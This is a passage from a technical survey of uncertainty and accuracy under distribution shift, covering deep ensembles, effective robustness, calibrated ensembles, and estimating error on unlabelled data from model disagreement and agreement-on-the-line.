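Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, reached the opposite conclusion for tabular and time-series data, where they found that BatchEnsemble matched deep ensembles. One of their tests is consistent with both studies. On California housing data, the variance between BatchEnsemble's members rose from 0.001 on familiar inputs to 0.073 under shift, while the deep ensemble's rose from 0.001 to 0.386. BatchEnsemble's members thus differed far less under shift than separately trained ones, but this did no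 harm on this task, for reasons related to regression.

Fine-tuned language models may have a similar problem. Seligmann and colleagues report that fine-tuning large transformer-based language models was the one setting where ensembling didn't bring its usual benefit. In that setting, a variational method applied only to the last layer was far more accurate than the alternatives, and SWAG, which estimates a range of plausible weights from snapshots taken during training, was best calibrated. Ensembling probably failed because fine-tuned members all start from the same pretrained weights, so they differ less than members that start from random ones. The study tested text classifiers from 2023 on two tasks, and its results would need to be repeated before anyone relied on them for today's much larger models.

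Ensemble members can also differ for the wrong reason. Medical researchers often estimate accuracy by cross-validation, splitting their data into five parts and training five networks, each on a different four fifths. They then reuse these networks as an ensemble, whose members disagree partly because each was trained on a different set of patients. Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Folds*, examined 14 studies of uncertainty in image segmentation. Ten claimed to use deep ensembles, but seven of those ten had used cross-validation networks.

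Kirscher and colleagues trained deep ensembles and cross-validation ensembles, each with five members, on three datasets of MRI scans, CT scans and photographs of the retina. Segmentation accuracy was nearly the same for both. On familiar data, the deep ensembles had a lower average calibration error, which is a different measure from the adaptive calibration error described earlier. Their error was 16.7% for MRI, 18.3% for CT and 17.9% for the retina, compared with 19.3%, 19.6% and 19.9% for the cross-validation ensembles. Part of this gain may come from the amount of training data, since each member of a deep ensemble trains on every case and each cross-validation member trains on only 80% of them.

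Kirscher and colleagues compared the two kinds of ensemble under shift, using scans from another hospital or with unusual anatomy. The deep ensemble's average calibration error was lower by 2.5, 1.5 and 0.8 points on the three datasets, but the 95% interval for the difference included zero for MRI and the retina. The shifted MRI set had only four patients. They conclude that neither kind of ensemble consistently wins under shift. On a second measure, which concentrates on the edges of the outlined region, the deep ensemble was better on all three datasets, and no interval included zero. These results compare the ensembles with each other, so they don't show how much either one's calibration degraded. Both already had errors of 17% to 20% on familiar scans, so neither was well calibrated on this measure before the shift.

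### When the target is a number

Gustafsson and colleagues use a noisy sine curve to show how a regression model can be overconfident outside its training range. They trained a network that predicts its own variance on inputs between −3 and 3. Inside that range, it learned both the curve and the noise. Outside it, the network's predictions were wrong but its uncertainty band stayed narrow. When they averaged predictions over 1,000 plausible sets of weights, the band widened where there were no data.

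Blørstad and colleagues' housing data show how much the band can widen. They scaled the data to lie between 0 and 1, then moved the records with the most extreme values of two important features from the training set to the test set.

| Method on shifted California data | Typical error | Average predicted variance | Square root of that variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | about 0.54 | 0.044 | 0.21 |
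| Monte Carlo dropout | about 0.54 | 0.226 | 0.48 |
| BatchEnsemble | about 0.18 | 0.111 | 0.33 |
| Deep ensemble | about 0.18 | 0.417 | 0.65 |

The typical error is the root mean squared error, so a model whose variances are right on average would have the same value in the first and last columns. The single network's predicted spread was well below its error. The deep ensemble's was more than three times its error, and BatchEnsemble's was nearly twice its error. Averaging made the predictions three times as accurate as the single network's, but it also made the predicted spread far too large.

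Even so, the single network's intervals had the best coverage. Coverage counts every record equally, whereas a few records with enormous errors can dominate the typical error. The single network was probably reasonable on most records and badly wrong on a few. All the models' intervals were already too wide on the unshifted data, and the ensemble's extra variance made this worse. The deep ensemble had the best NLL, so it is the better choice here for a user mainly worried about rare, very large errors, but not for one who needs accurate interval widths.

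On the second dataset, of diabetes patients, the same procedure barely changed the errors, the variances or the disagreement between ensemble members. Removing extreme values acts as a shift only if the model relied on those values.

Gustafsson (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, broadened the question to eight image datasets, each with its own kind of shift. He tested many common uncertainty methods and two scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, and reported that they have important limitations. He presents the benchmark as a challenge to the field. This contrasts with his earlier recommendation of ensembles as the default, although that recommendation was based on a comparison with dropout and did not address whether either method is good enough.

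### Choosing a method before the shift arrives

Developers usually have to choose a model using only familiar data. Ovadia and colleagues warned in 2019 that better calibration on familiar data does not usually mean better calibration under shift. Lehmann and colleagues later tested this by ranking their 16 encoders by ECE on clean images and again on damaged ones. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Between clean images and moderate cloud, τ was 0.07. Clean accuracy predicted ECE under cloud somewhat better, but τ was still only 0.27. These figures are imprecise because there were so few encoders, though agreement between the rankings declined under all three kinds of damage.

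Accuracy alone is also an unreliable guide to calibration. Lehmann and colleagues report that *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) and a later study found that more accurate models are better calibrated mainly among the strongest models, and that this relationship doesn't carry over from one dataset to another.

Simulated damage is more informative than clean data if it resembles the damage expected in use. The encoders' ECE rankings under moderate and severe cloud had a τ of 0.72, so a developer learns a good deal about severe cloud by testing on moderate cloud. But the ranking can change with the type of damage. Swin-Tiny, an encoder trained on ordinary photographs, had the lowest ECE under moderate cloud, at 0.09. Its ECE was also 0.09 under motion blur of the same grade, but there it ranked in the middle of the group, and another encoder had an ECE of 0.04.

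## Checking whether the gain exceeds what ordinary accuracy predicts

Deep ensembles usually beat their members on both familiar and shifted data. Among single networks, those that do better on familiar data also tend to do better under shift. An evaluator who compares an ensemble only with its own members therefore can't tell whether averaging protects against shift in particular or simply produces a better classifier.

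*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) defines effective robustness as a model's accuracy on shifted data beyond what its accuracy on familiar data predicts.

### How the test works

1. Collect many single models that developers trained on the same data without special measures against shift. They should cover a wide range of accuracy. Taori and colleagues used 78 ImageNet classifiers.
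2. Measure each model's accuracy on a familiar test set and on a shifted one. Both sets need the same classes, so if the shifted set contains only 113 of them, the familiar set has to be cut to those 113.
3. Transform both accuracies with the logit, $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Some researchers use the probit instead, the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution, which has a similar effect.
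4. Fit a straight line to the transformed points and convert it back to ordinary accuracies. This gives a function $\beta$ that predicts shifted accuracy from familiar accuracy.
5. Subtract the prediction from what the ensemble actually achieved:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\left(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}}(f)\right)$$

Suppose single models with 90% accuracy on familiar data reach 70% on shifted data, and those with 95% reach 80%. A developer averages the predictions of several 90% models and gets an ensemble with 95% accuracy on familiar data and 80% on shifted data. The ensemble is ten points better than its members under shift, but its effective robustness is zero because single models with 95% accuracy on familiar data also reach 80%. If the ensemble had reached 83% on shifted data, its effective robustness would be three points.

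A lead that widens as corruption gets worse is not by itself evidence that an ensemble has effective robustness. Under shift, the same ensemble's lead over a member doubles from five points to ten, and its accuracy falls by 15 points while the member's falls by 20. These are two common measures of robustness, but the better single model does equally well on both.

The logit transformation matters most for models whose accuracy is far from that of the models used to fit the line. At 93% accuracy on familiar data, a line through the two raw points predicts 76% accuracy on shifted data, and a line through their logits predicts 75.6%. At 60%, the raw line predicts 10% and the logit line 39%. At 99%, they predict 88% and 93%. An ensemble that scored 99% on familiar data and 93% on shifted data would therefore have five points of effective robustness by the raw line and none by the logit line.

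Taori and colleagues also define relative robustness, the gain in shifted accuracy over the model that the developer started from. A useful method should score above zero on both effective and relative robustness, because a method can have one without the other. On a test of whether classifiers stay correct across neighbouring video frames, networks trained against adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but those based on ResNet-50, a standard architecture, were 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50. The ensemble in the example has ten points of relative robustness but no effective robustness.

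### Why models fall on a line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how widely the relationship holds, using more than 3,000 trained models ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers. The line's $R^2$, the share of variation in shifted accuracy that it accounts for, was 0.996 for ImageNet models on ImageNetV2, 0.991 for CIFAR-10 models on CINIC-10, and 0.984 for satellite images taken in later years than the training images. Changing hyperparameters, stopping training early or using as little as 1% of the training data moved a model along the line but not off it.

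They offer a simple model of how such a line can arise. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, and let the input be Gaussian around $y\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$, so its accuracy is

$$\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}} = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right)$$

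where $\Phi$ is the Gaussian cumulative distribution. The shift replaces $\mu$ by $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length one and $\beta$ is now a fixed number, and it replaces $\sigma$ by $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

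If the weights are independent of $\Delta$, the last term is of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, so when $d$ is large every classifier lies close to one line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. A slope of 0.7 lowers accuracy from 90% to 81.5%, or from 95% to 87.5%.

This model also suggests why an ensemble would stay on the line. Averaging the scores of several linear classifiers gives another linear classifier. Its weights may point more nearly along $\mu$, which raises both accuracies, but they are still independent of $\Delta$. To rise above the line, the classifier would need some information about the shift, and training more networks on the same data doesn't provide any. Real networks aren't linear, and deep ensembles average probabilities instead of scores, so this is only an intuition. It does fit the finding of Taori and colleagues that most of the robustness methods they tested did not lift models above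 the line for natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, which didn't help reliably. One network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes ended 2.1 points above the line, while another trained on 300 million images ended 0.23 points below it.

### Where the ensembles fall

Abe and colleagues applied the test to deep ensembles in 2022. They reused 137 CIFAR-10 networks from Miller and colleagues and the 78 ImageNet networks from Taori and colleagues, and trained ten CIFAR-10 architectures and a few ImageNet ones to build ensembles of four. They extended the test from accuracy to NLL, the Brier score and rESCE, the calibration error with squared gaps. On these measures, an effectively robust ensemble would lie below the single models' line.

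The ensembles lay among the single models on all these measures. The table gives the $R^2$ of lines fitted to single models, ensembles, and both together.

| Measure | CINIC-10: single | CINIC-10: ensembles | CINIC-10: both | ImageNetV2: single | ImageNetV2: ensembles | ImageNetV2: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.883 | 0.848 | 0.853 | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| NLL | 0.864 | 0.896 | 0.894 | 0.984 | 0.991 | 0.989 |
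| Brier score | 0.890 | 0.873 | 0.876 | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.989 |
| rESCE | 0.632 | 0.801 | 0.791 | 0.090 | 0.113 | 0.111 |

The ImageNetV2 results for error, NLL and Brier score are the strongest evidence. One line through all 367 points fits about as well as separate lines for ensembles and single networks, so any consistent gap between them is probably small. The rESCE line for ImageNetV2 fits so poorly that points near it provide little evidence of a shared trend.

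Abe and colleagues report that all the accuracy trend lines had correlations above 0.84 and that their coefficients differed by at most 1%, meaning one percentage point. For CINIC-10, the coefficient was 0.029 for single models and 0.039 for ensembles, a gap that could be chance given standard errors of 0.006 and 0.002. The coefficients appear to be intercepts, although the tables don't label them as such. On ImageNetV2 they are about 0.10, and a slope that low would mean that a model ten points better on ImageNet was only one point better on ImageNetV2, which contradicts Taori and colleagues' plot. If they are intercepts, the tables don't give the slopes, and the overlap of the points is better evidence than the coefficients. The fits also use raw scores without the logit transform. The table for CIFAR-10.1, another newly collected test set, repeats the CINIC-10 table digit for digit, so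 one of the two must be a copying error.

Comparing an ensemble directly with a single network of similar accuracy avoids these problems. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks had 94.26% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 86.10% on CIFAR-10.1, while a single wider network had 94.28% and 86.26%. Their Brier scores also matched on both test sets, at about 0.084 and 0.210.

Combining different architectures didn't help either. Abe and colleagues sorted single networks into groups with similar accuracy on familiar data and drew four at random from each group. These mixed ensembles fell on the same trend as ensembles of one architecture. So did implicit ensembles, which imitate several networks with one, but the study included only 18 of them. Five used Monte Carlo dropout and 13 used MIMO, which trains one network to process several inputs at once and give a separate prediction for each.

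The exception was the ordinary ECE. On CIFAR-10.1, ensembles had a lower ECE under shift than single models with a similar ECE on familiar data, though on the other two pairs of test sets the two groups mostly overlapped. But ECE on familiar data is a poor predictor of ECE under shift, so there is no reliable trend to compare ensembles against. It is therefore unclear whether ensembles have a lower ECE under shift only because they are better classifiers.

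### The wider networks of 2019

Ovadia and colleagues' wider networks did no better under shift, but this may be consistent with Abe and colleagues' results. Ovadia and colleagues varied capacity, while Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single models that matched them on familiar data. If doubling the width barely improved the 2019 network on familiar data, it would have stayed at about the same point on the line while the ensemble moved further along it. Both findings would then hold, since extra width doesn't guarantee better performance on familiar data, but a single network that does perform as well as the ensemble there will usually match it under shift.

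*CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of gradually increasing shifts, supports this reading. Larger single models lost less accuracy under shift, but the number of parameters didn't explain the improvement after controlling for accuracy on familiar data. There is also some theory for why a larger network can stand in for an ensemble. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) prove in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* that, for a simplified kind of regression model, large ensembles of overparameterized members generalise almost identically to one model with the same total number of parameters.

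### Shifts without a line

Effective robustness is meaningful only if accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on shifted data, and on some shifts it doesn't. One example is Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides from different hospitals, which Seligmann and colleagues left out of their main comparison. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on its familiar data scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital. The spread remained when they averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs. On such data an evaluator has no reliable baseline for an ensemble's score, and one good result may be luck.

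Simulated noise can also weaken the linear relationship. When Miller and colleagues added uncorrelated Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, $R^2$ was 0.44. When the noise had the same pixel correlations as the images, $R^2$ was 0.93. Their theory predicts this difference because the line depends on the shift preserving the shape of the data's covariance. Abe and colleagues found that single models also deviated from the line under severe ImageNet corruptions, but ensembles still overlapped heavily with the single models.

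*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data can even be negatively correlated when the training data is noisy and includes nuisance features, which carry no useful signal. A developer who picks the ensemble with the best accuracy on familiar data would then be picking a worse one for the shifted data.

Test sets built from one model's mistakes can make an ordinary accuracy gain look like robustness. ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than a ResNet-50 scored near chance on it, while above that level each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. An ensemble two points more accurate than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet should therefore gain at least 16 points on ImageNet-A, even with no effective robustness.

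### Combining a standard and a robust model

An ensemble can be more accurate under shift than its accuracy on familiar data predicts if one of its members is. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) paired a standard model with one trained or adapted to withstand shift, usually with some loss of accuracy on familiar data. For example, the standard model might be a pretrained network with all its weights fine-tuned, and the robust one the same network with only its last layer trained. They fitted a temperature to each model on familiar data so that its average confidence matched its accuracy, then averaged the two models' probabilities.

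Over 11 natural shifts, the standard models averaged 88.7% accuracy on familiar data and 65.2% on shifted data. The robust models averaged 86.8% and 72.3%, and the ensembles 90.3% and 74.5%. Kumar and colleagues didn't fit a line relating the two accuracies, but some of their results are hard to explain without effective robustness. On Entity-30, where the shifted images show new subtypes of familiar categories, the ensemble beat the standard model by 0.1 points on familiar data (93.7% against 93.6%) and by 4.0 points on shifted data (64.7% against 60.7%).

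They ran a further comparison on the datasets where they had several copies of each kind of model, and it shows where the gain comes from:

| Calibrated ensemble of two | Familiar accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard models | 90.7% | 68.8% |
| Two robust models | 89.7% | 76.2% |
| One of each | 91.8% | 76.5% |

The pair of standard models is the closest to an ordinary deep ensemble, and it does far worse under shift. Two robust models are nearly as accurate under shift as the mixed pair. Mixing adds about two points on familiar data, so the developer no longer has to choose between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy under shift. This is compatible with Abe and colleagues' result for mixed architectures, whose members differed in design but had no special training against shift.

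Here the members are calibrated before averaging, whereas the earlier advice was to scale afterwards. Two very different models may be overconfident to different degrees, and without this step the more overconfident one dominates the average. Over 14 datasets, calibrating first raised the ensembles' accuracy on shifted data from 73.1% to 74.7%. Choosing the members' weights to maximise accuracy on familiar data did worse, at 72.1%. As in the earlier tests, the temperatures didn't keep the models calibrated on shifted data. The standard models' ECE was 1.6% on familiar data and 11.3% on shifted data, and the robust models' ECE was 2.3% and 6.8%.

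The method fails when a misleading cue reverses. In the Waterbirds dataset, most training images show waterbirds against water and landbirds against land, and the shifted images swap the backgrounds. The background then leads the standard model toward the wrong class, so adding its predictions lowers the robust model's accuracy. On three shifts of this kind, shifted accuracy for the worst-served group averaged 60.9% for the standard models and 83.2% for the robust ones. Kumar and colleagues' overall averages imply about 75% for the ensembles. A developer who expects such a reversal would do better with the robust model alone.

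### Pretrained and fine-tuned members

Pretraining can change the line that relates accuracy under shift to in-distribution accuracy. Miller and colleagues found that ImageNet networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or on satellite images fell on the same line as networks trained from scratch. For wildlife photographs from new camera locations, fine-tuned networks followed a different line. Evaluators should therefore compare an ensemble of fine-tuned networks with single fine-tuned networks. If they use a line fitted to networks trained from scratch, they could mistake gains from pretraining for gains from ensembling.

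Recent evidence on ensembles of this kind is indirect. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) attributes the similarity of fine-tuned members to their tendency to settle in the same region of the loss landscape. An ensemble of them would probably stay close to its members on the line. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) covers real shifts such as new mammography scanners and new ways of staining tissue, but it measures calibration, not effective robustness.

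### If the ensemble is already running

An existing ensemble is just as useful despite this finding. In the worked example, it is still ten points more accurate under shift than any of its members. Abe and colleagues themselves recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network on familiar and shifted data, and they note that training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always easy.

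The owner shouldn't assume that the ensemble will hold up better than an equally accurate single network. If single models with 95% accuracy fall to 80% under a known shift, 80% is also the sensible forecast for an ensemble with 95% accuracy. The choice between an ensemble and an equally accurate single network then depends mainly on the cost of training and running each. The result concerns average scores over a whole test set, so it doesn't show whether disagreement between members helps identify the inputs that the ensemble gets wrong.

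An owner can get many of the points for the test with little computation, because networks saved partway through training and networks trained on part of the data usually lie on the same line. The collection also needs some single models about as accurate as the ensemble, or the line has to be extended beyond the data. The shifted test set must be large enough too. With 2,000 images and 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 1.8 points either way, so a one-point advantage could easily be chance. The images all need labels, which the owner of a deployed system often doesn't have.

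## Estimating error on unlabelled shifted data from disagreement

The disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which two networks predict different classes, averaged over all pairs if there are more than two networks. Computing it requires running every ensemble member on the new data, but it doesn't require labels. The rate ignores the networks' probabilities, so it is cruder than the entropy-based disagreement used for single inputs. It also estimates error only for the whole dataset. A rate of 8% may suggest that about 8% of predictions are wrong, but it doesn't identify which ones.

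### Two training runs

Two networks that are each wrong on 10% of inputs can disagree on between 0% of inputs, if they make identical errors, and 20%, if their errors never overlap. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that they usually disagree on about 10%, which matches the error of one network. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm.) Nakkiran and Bansal had reported this match in 2020 for networks trained on separate datasets. Jiang and colleagues expected networks trained on the same data to disagree much less, but the match nearly held for them too.

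The table gives averages over 100 networks of one architecture, trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| What differs between the runs | Test error | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training data | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training data | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

Deep ensembles resemble the first two rows, where disagreement underestimated error by about three points. Across many training settings, the error of such networks was typically 1 to 1.3 times their disagreement rate, so a rate of 8% on familiar data suggests an error of about 8% to 10%. This is the error of a typical member, and the ensemble's own error is usually lower.

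### Why calibration makes the rates match

The proof is short when there are two classes, A and B. Imagine that a developer repeats the training run a very large number of times, and take all the inputs on which a share $q$ of the networks predicts A. Two networks picked at random give different answers on such an input with probability

$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

Suppose the vote shares are calibrated, so A is correct for a share $q$ of these inputs. Where A is correct, a randomly picked network is wrong with probability $1-q$, and where B is correct, it is wrong with probability $q$. Its error rate over the group is $q(1-q) + (1-q)q$, which equals the disagreement rate. This holds for every value of $q$, so the two rates match over the whole dataset.

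If 90% of the networks vote for A on a set of inputs, and A is right for 90% of those inputs, the disagreement rate and the error rate are both 18%. Suppose a shift leaves the votes unchanged but makes A right for only 70% of the inputs. The disagreement rate is still 18%, but the error rate is now 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 34%.

With more classes, Jiang and colleagues need only class-aggregated calibration, which pools the vote shares for all classes and requires that classes with a vote share of $q$ are correct a fraction $q$ of the time. They prove that the gap between the disagreement rate and the error rate is at most the calibration error measured this way. The bound is loose. For the networks that differed only in their starting weights, it was 9.8 points and the actual gap was 3.0.

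### The condition needs labels too

Kirsch and Gal, in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the theorem assumes almost everything it concludes. If $v_k$ is the share of networks that vote for class $k$, two random networks agree on an input with probability $\sum_k v_k^2$. This is also the probability that a random network is right if the vote shares are the true class probabilities. The disagreement rate is therefore the error rate that the votes imply. Class-aggregated calibration means that the implied and actual rates match at every vote share, and averaging over vote shares gives the theorem.

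The objection matters most under shift, because checking the calibration condition on a new dataset requires labels, which the model's owner could use to count the errors directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this in the final version of their paper.

Kirsch and Gal also tested whether the condition holds. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured three kinds of calibration error on its test set and on CINIC-10. As they included inputs with more disagreement, all three errors grew, and they were markedly worse on CINIC-10. Test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, apart from an offset, but without labels one wouldn't know the size of that offset.

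Jiang and colleagues had mixed results under shift on PACS, a dataset that shows the same seven classes in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement was close to the error except when the networks were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs. A model's owner could not have identified these failures from the unlabelled images alone.

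### Agreement on the line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate the offset for many shifts. Where the accuracy line from the previous section holds, agreement between pairs of networks, plotted the same way, follows a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. An owner needs labels to draw the accuracy line but not the agreement line, so the agreement line can stand in for it. The procedure has six steps:

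1. Collect at least three networks trained on the familiar data, and preferably many more with a wide range of accuracies.
2. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled familiar data that it did not train on.
3. For each pair, measure how often the two networks agree on the familiar data and on the unlabelled shifted data.
4. Transform all these shares with the probit $\Phi^{-1}$, and fit a line with slope $a$ and intercept $b$ that predicts shifted agreement from familiar agreement.
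5. Check the fit. If $R^2$ is well below 0.95, the accuracy line probably doesn't hold either, and the estimate is unreliable.
6. Put a network's familiar accuracy into the line: $\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}} \approx \Phi\left(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}}) + b\right)$.

On CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, it predicts 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1. The true accuracy line, with a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216, gives 87.9%.

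Baek and colleagues call this version ALine-S. A second version, ALine-D, also uses each pair's own agreement. Let $A_i$ be network $i$'s accuracy and $G_{ij}$ the agreement of networks $i$ and $j$ on familiar data, with a prime for the same quantities on shifted data. If both lines hold, then

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(A'_i)+\Phi^{-1}(A'_j)}{2} = \Phi^{-1}(G'_{ij}) + a\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(A_i)+\Phi^{-1}(A_j)}{2} - \Phi^{-1}(G_{ij})\right)$$

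Only the shifted accuracies on the left are unknown. Each pair of networks gives one equation, so three networks are enough to solve for these accuracies, and with more networks least squares gives the best fit. The bracket corrects for networks agreeing more often than they are right on familiar data. Suppose two networks agree on 92% of the shifted data. If their agreement and accuracy are equal on familiar data, the bracket is zero and the estimated error is 8%, the same as the disagreement rate. If they instead agree on 96% of familiar data but are 94% accurate there, and the slope is 0.9, the estimate rises to 11%.

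The table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points. The confidence threshold method uses familiar data to choose a threshold such that the share of predictions with confidence below it equals the error rate. It then uses the share below that threshold on shifted data as the estimated error rate there. Raw agreement uses the rate at which two models agree as the estimate of their accuracy.

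| Shifted data | $R^2$ of agreement line | ALine-D | Confidence threshold | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras (iWildCam) | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

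Raw agreement did badly partly because Baek and colleagues paired networks of different architectures, whereas Jiang and colleagues' result concerns repeated runs of a single architecture. The agreement line's main advantage is the check in step 5, which flagged both datasets where the accuracy line fails. It did not flag CIFAR-10.2, where the slopes of the two lines differed significantly. For a network with 95% accuracy on familiar data, the agreement line predicts 87.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, while the accuracy line gives 83.6%.

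Five ensemble members of one architecture give ten pairs, but the pairs all lie at nearly the same point, so they can't determine a line. Copies of a network saved partway through training can supply the missing range. With the saved copies of a single network, Baek and colleagues' estimates were off by an average of 2.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2. Deep ensembles fall on the same accuracy line as single networks, so the owner can probably use the ensemble's own familiar accuracy in step 6. The matching slopes seem particular to neural networks, since the agreement lines generally didn't match the accuracy lines when Baek and colleagues tried random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older methods.

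### Newer tests and other shifts

Later work suggests that the errors in the table are too low for natural shifts. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten label-free estimators, including agreement-on-the-line, on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. Most ranked the models well on synthetic corruptions, but they generally failed on natural shifts, such as new camera locations, backgrounds and demographic groups. Agreement can even rise while the predictions are consistently wrong, according to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026). The paper's method uses a large pretrained model as a reference because the model's broad training should help it cope with new domains.

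Another approach aims to guarantee a minimum accuracy. *ODD* (2025) trains a second network, a critic, to disagree with the first on the new data. The more the critic disagrees, the lower the guaranteed accuracy. In tests on two-dimensional synthetic data, accounting for overlap between the old and new data gave tighter guarantees.

A label-free accuracy estimate could also help with recalibration, by choosing a temperature that makes average confidence match the estimate. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) tried this on networks that classify the nodes of a graph. On synthetic shifts, it roughly halved the calibration gap left by a temperature fitted to in-distribution data, but it overshot on two real datasets. Unlike in image and text classifiers, each prediction in these networks also depends on neighbouring nodes, so a shift in one node affects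 others.

### Pretrained networks

Agreement-on-the-line works only if networks agree less on shifted data than on familiar data, as their accuracy falls. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model may be too similar for this. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways of making them differ: random starting weights for the last layer, a different order of training data, and different subsets of the data. Only random last layers reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two, agreement stayed too high under shift. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the estimates were off by 15% of the true accuracy with random last layers and by 36% to 37% with the others. Those networks were linear classifiers on frozen features, so the method presumably depends on stopping training before they all converge to the same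 solution.

The method also worked for several different fine-tuned language models. For question-answering models moved from Wikipedia text to Reddit posts, ALine-S estimates were off by 3.5% of the true score, compared with 26.6% for raw agreement. But these results leave out every shift where the agreement line fitted poorly, and on ImageNetV2 the confidence threshold had a lower error (3.0% against 8.4%). The method failed for pretrained models used without fine-tuning.

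### Agreement between language models

People who use language models through an interface often can't fine-tune them, but they can ask several models the same questions. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), three models inferred people's ethnicity from their names in eight settings, and their agreement had a rank correlation of 0.98 with their accuracy. For vision-language models reading eye charts, *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.998 between accuracy and agreement with the majority answer. One configuration agreed with the majority on 44.2% of answers and was correct on 43.0%. Each model's answers counted towards the majority, which inflates agreement a little. The models also tended to answer "right", so on a chart where every symbol pointed right, agreement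 and accuracy would match even if the models couldn't read it.

Agreement can also be misleading on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on public benchmarks. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in one collection, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those, so comparing their answers would have revealed almost none of that error. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so agreement may become less informative as models improve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

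With three or more models, the pattern of agreement can also show which ones are more reliable. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, start from a guess at each model's reliability, estimate how likely each answer to each question is to be true, and re-estimate each model's reliability from how often it gave the likely answers. They repeat this until the estimates stop changing. Combining nine small language models with these estimates gave 76.9% accuracy on 1,560 questions, about the same as with weights fitted to labels. The method assumes that the models' errors are independent given the true answer. It also gets no information from questions on which all the models agree, so an error they all make can't lower any model's estimated reliability.

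### Checking the estimate with a few labels

Suppose two members of an ensemble agree on 92% of a new unlabelled dataset, so the naive estimate of their error is 8%. The dataset's owner then labels a random sample and finds that the members are wrong on 25% of it.

The 17-point gap between the two figures is shared error that the disagreement rate missed. If one member is right whenever the two disagree, each is wrong on half of the 8%, or 4% of all inputs. Their remaining errors, on 21% of inputs, occur where both give the same wrong answer. The naive estimate implied that such shared errors occur on only 4% of inputs.

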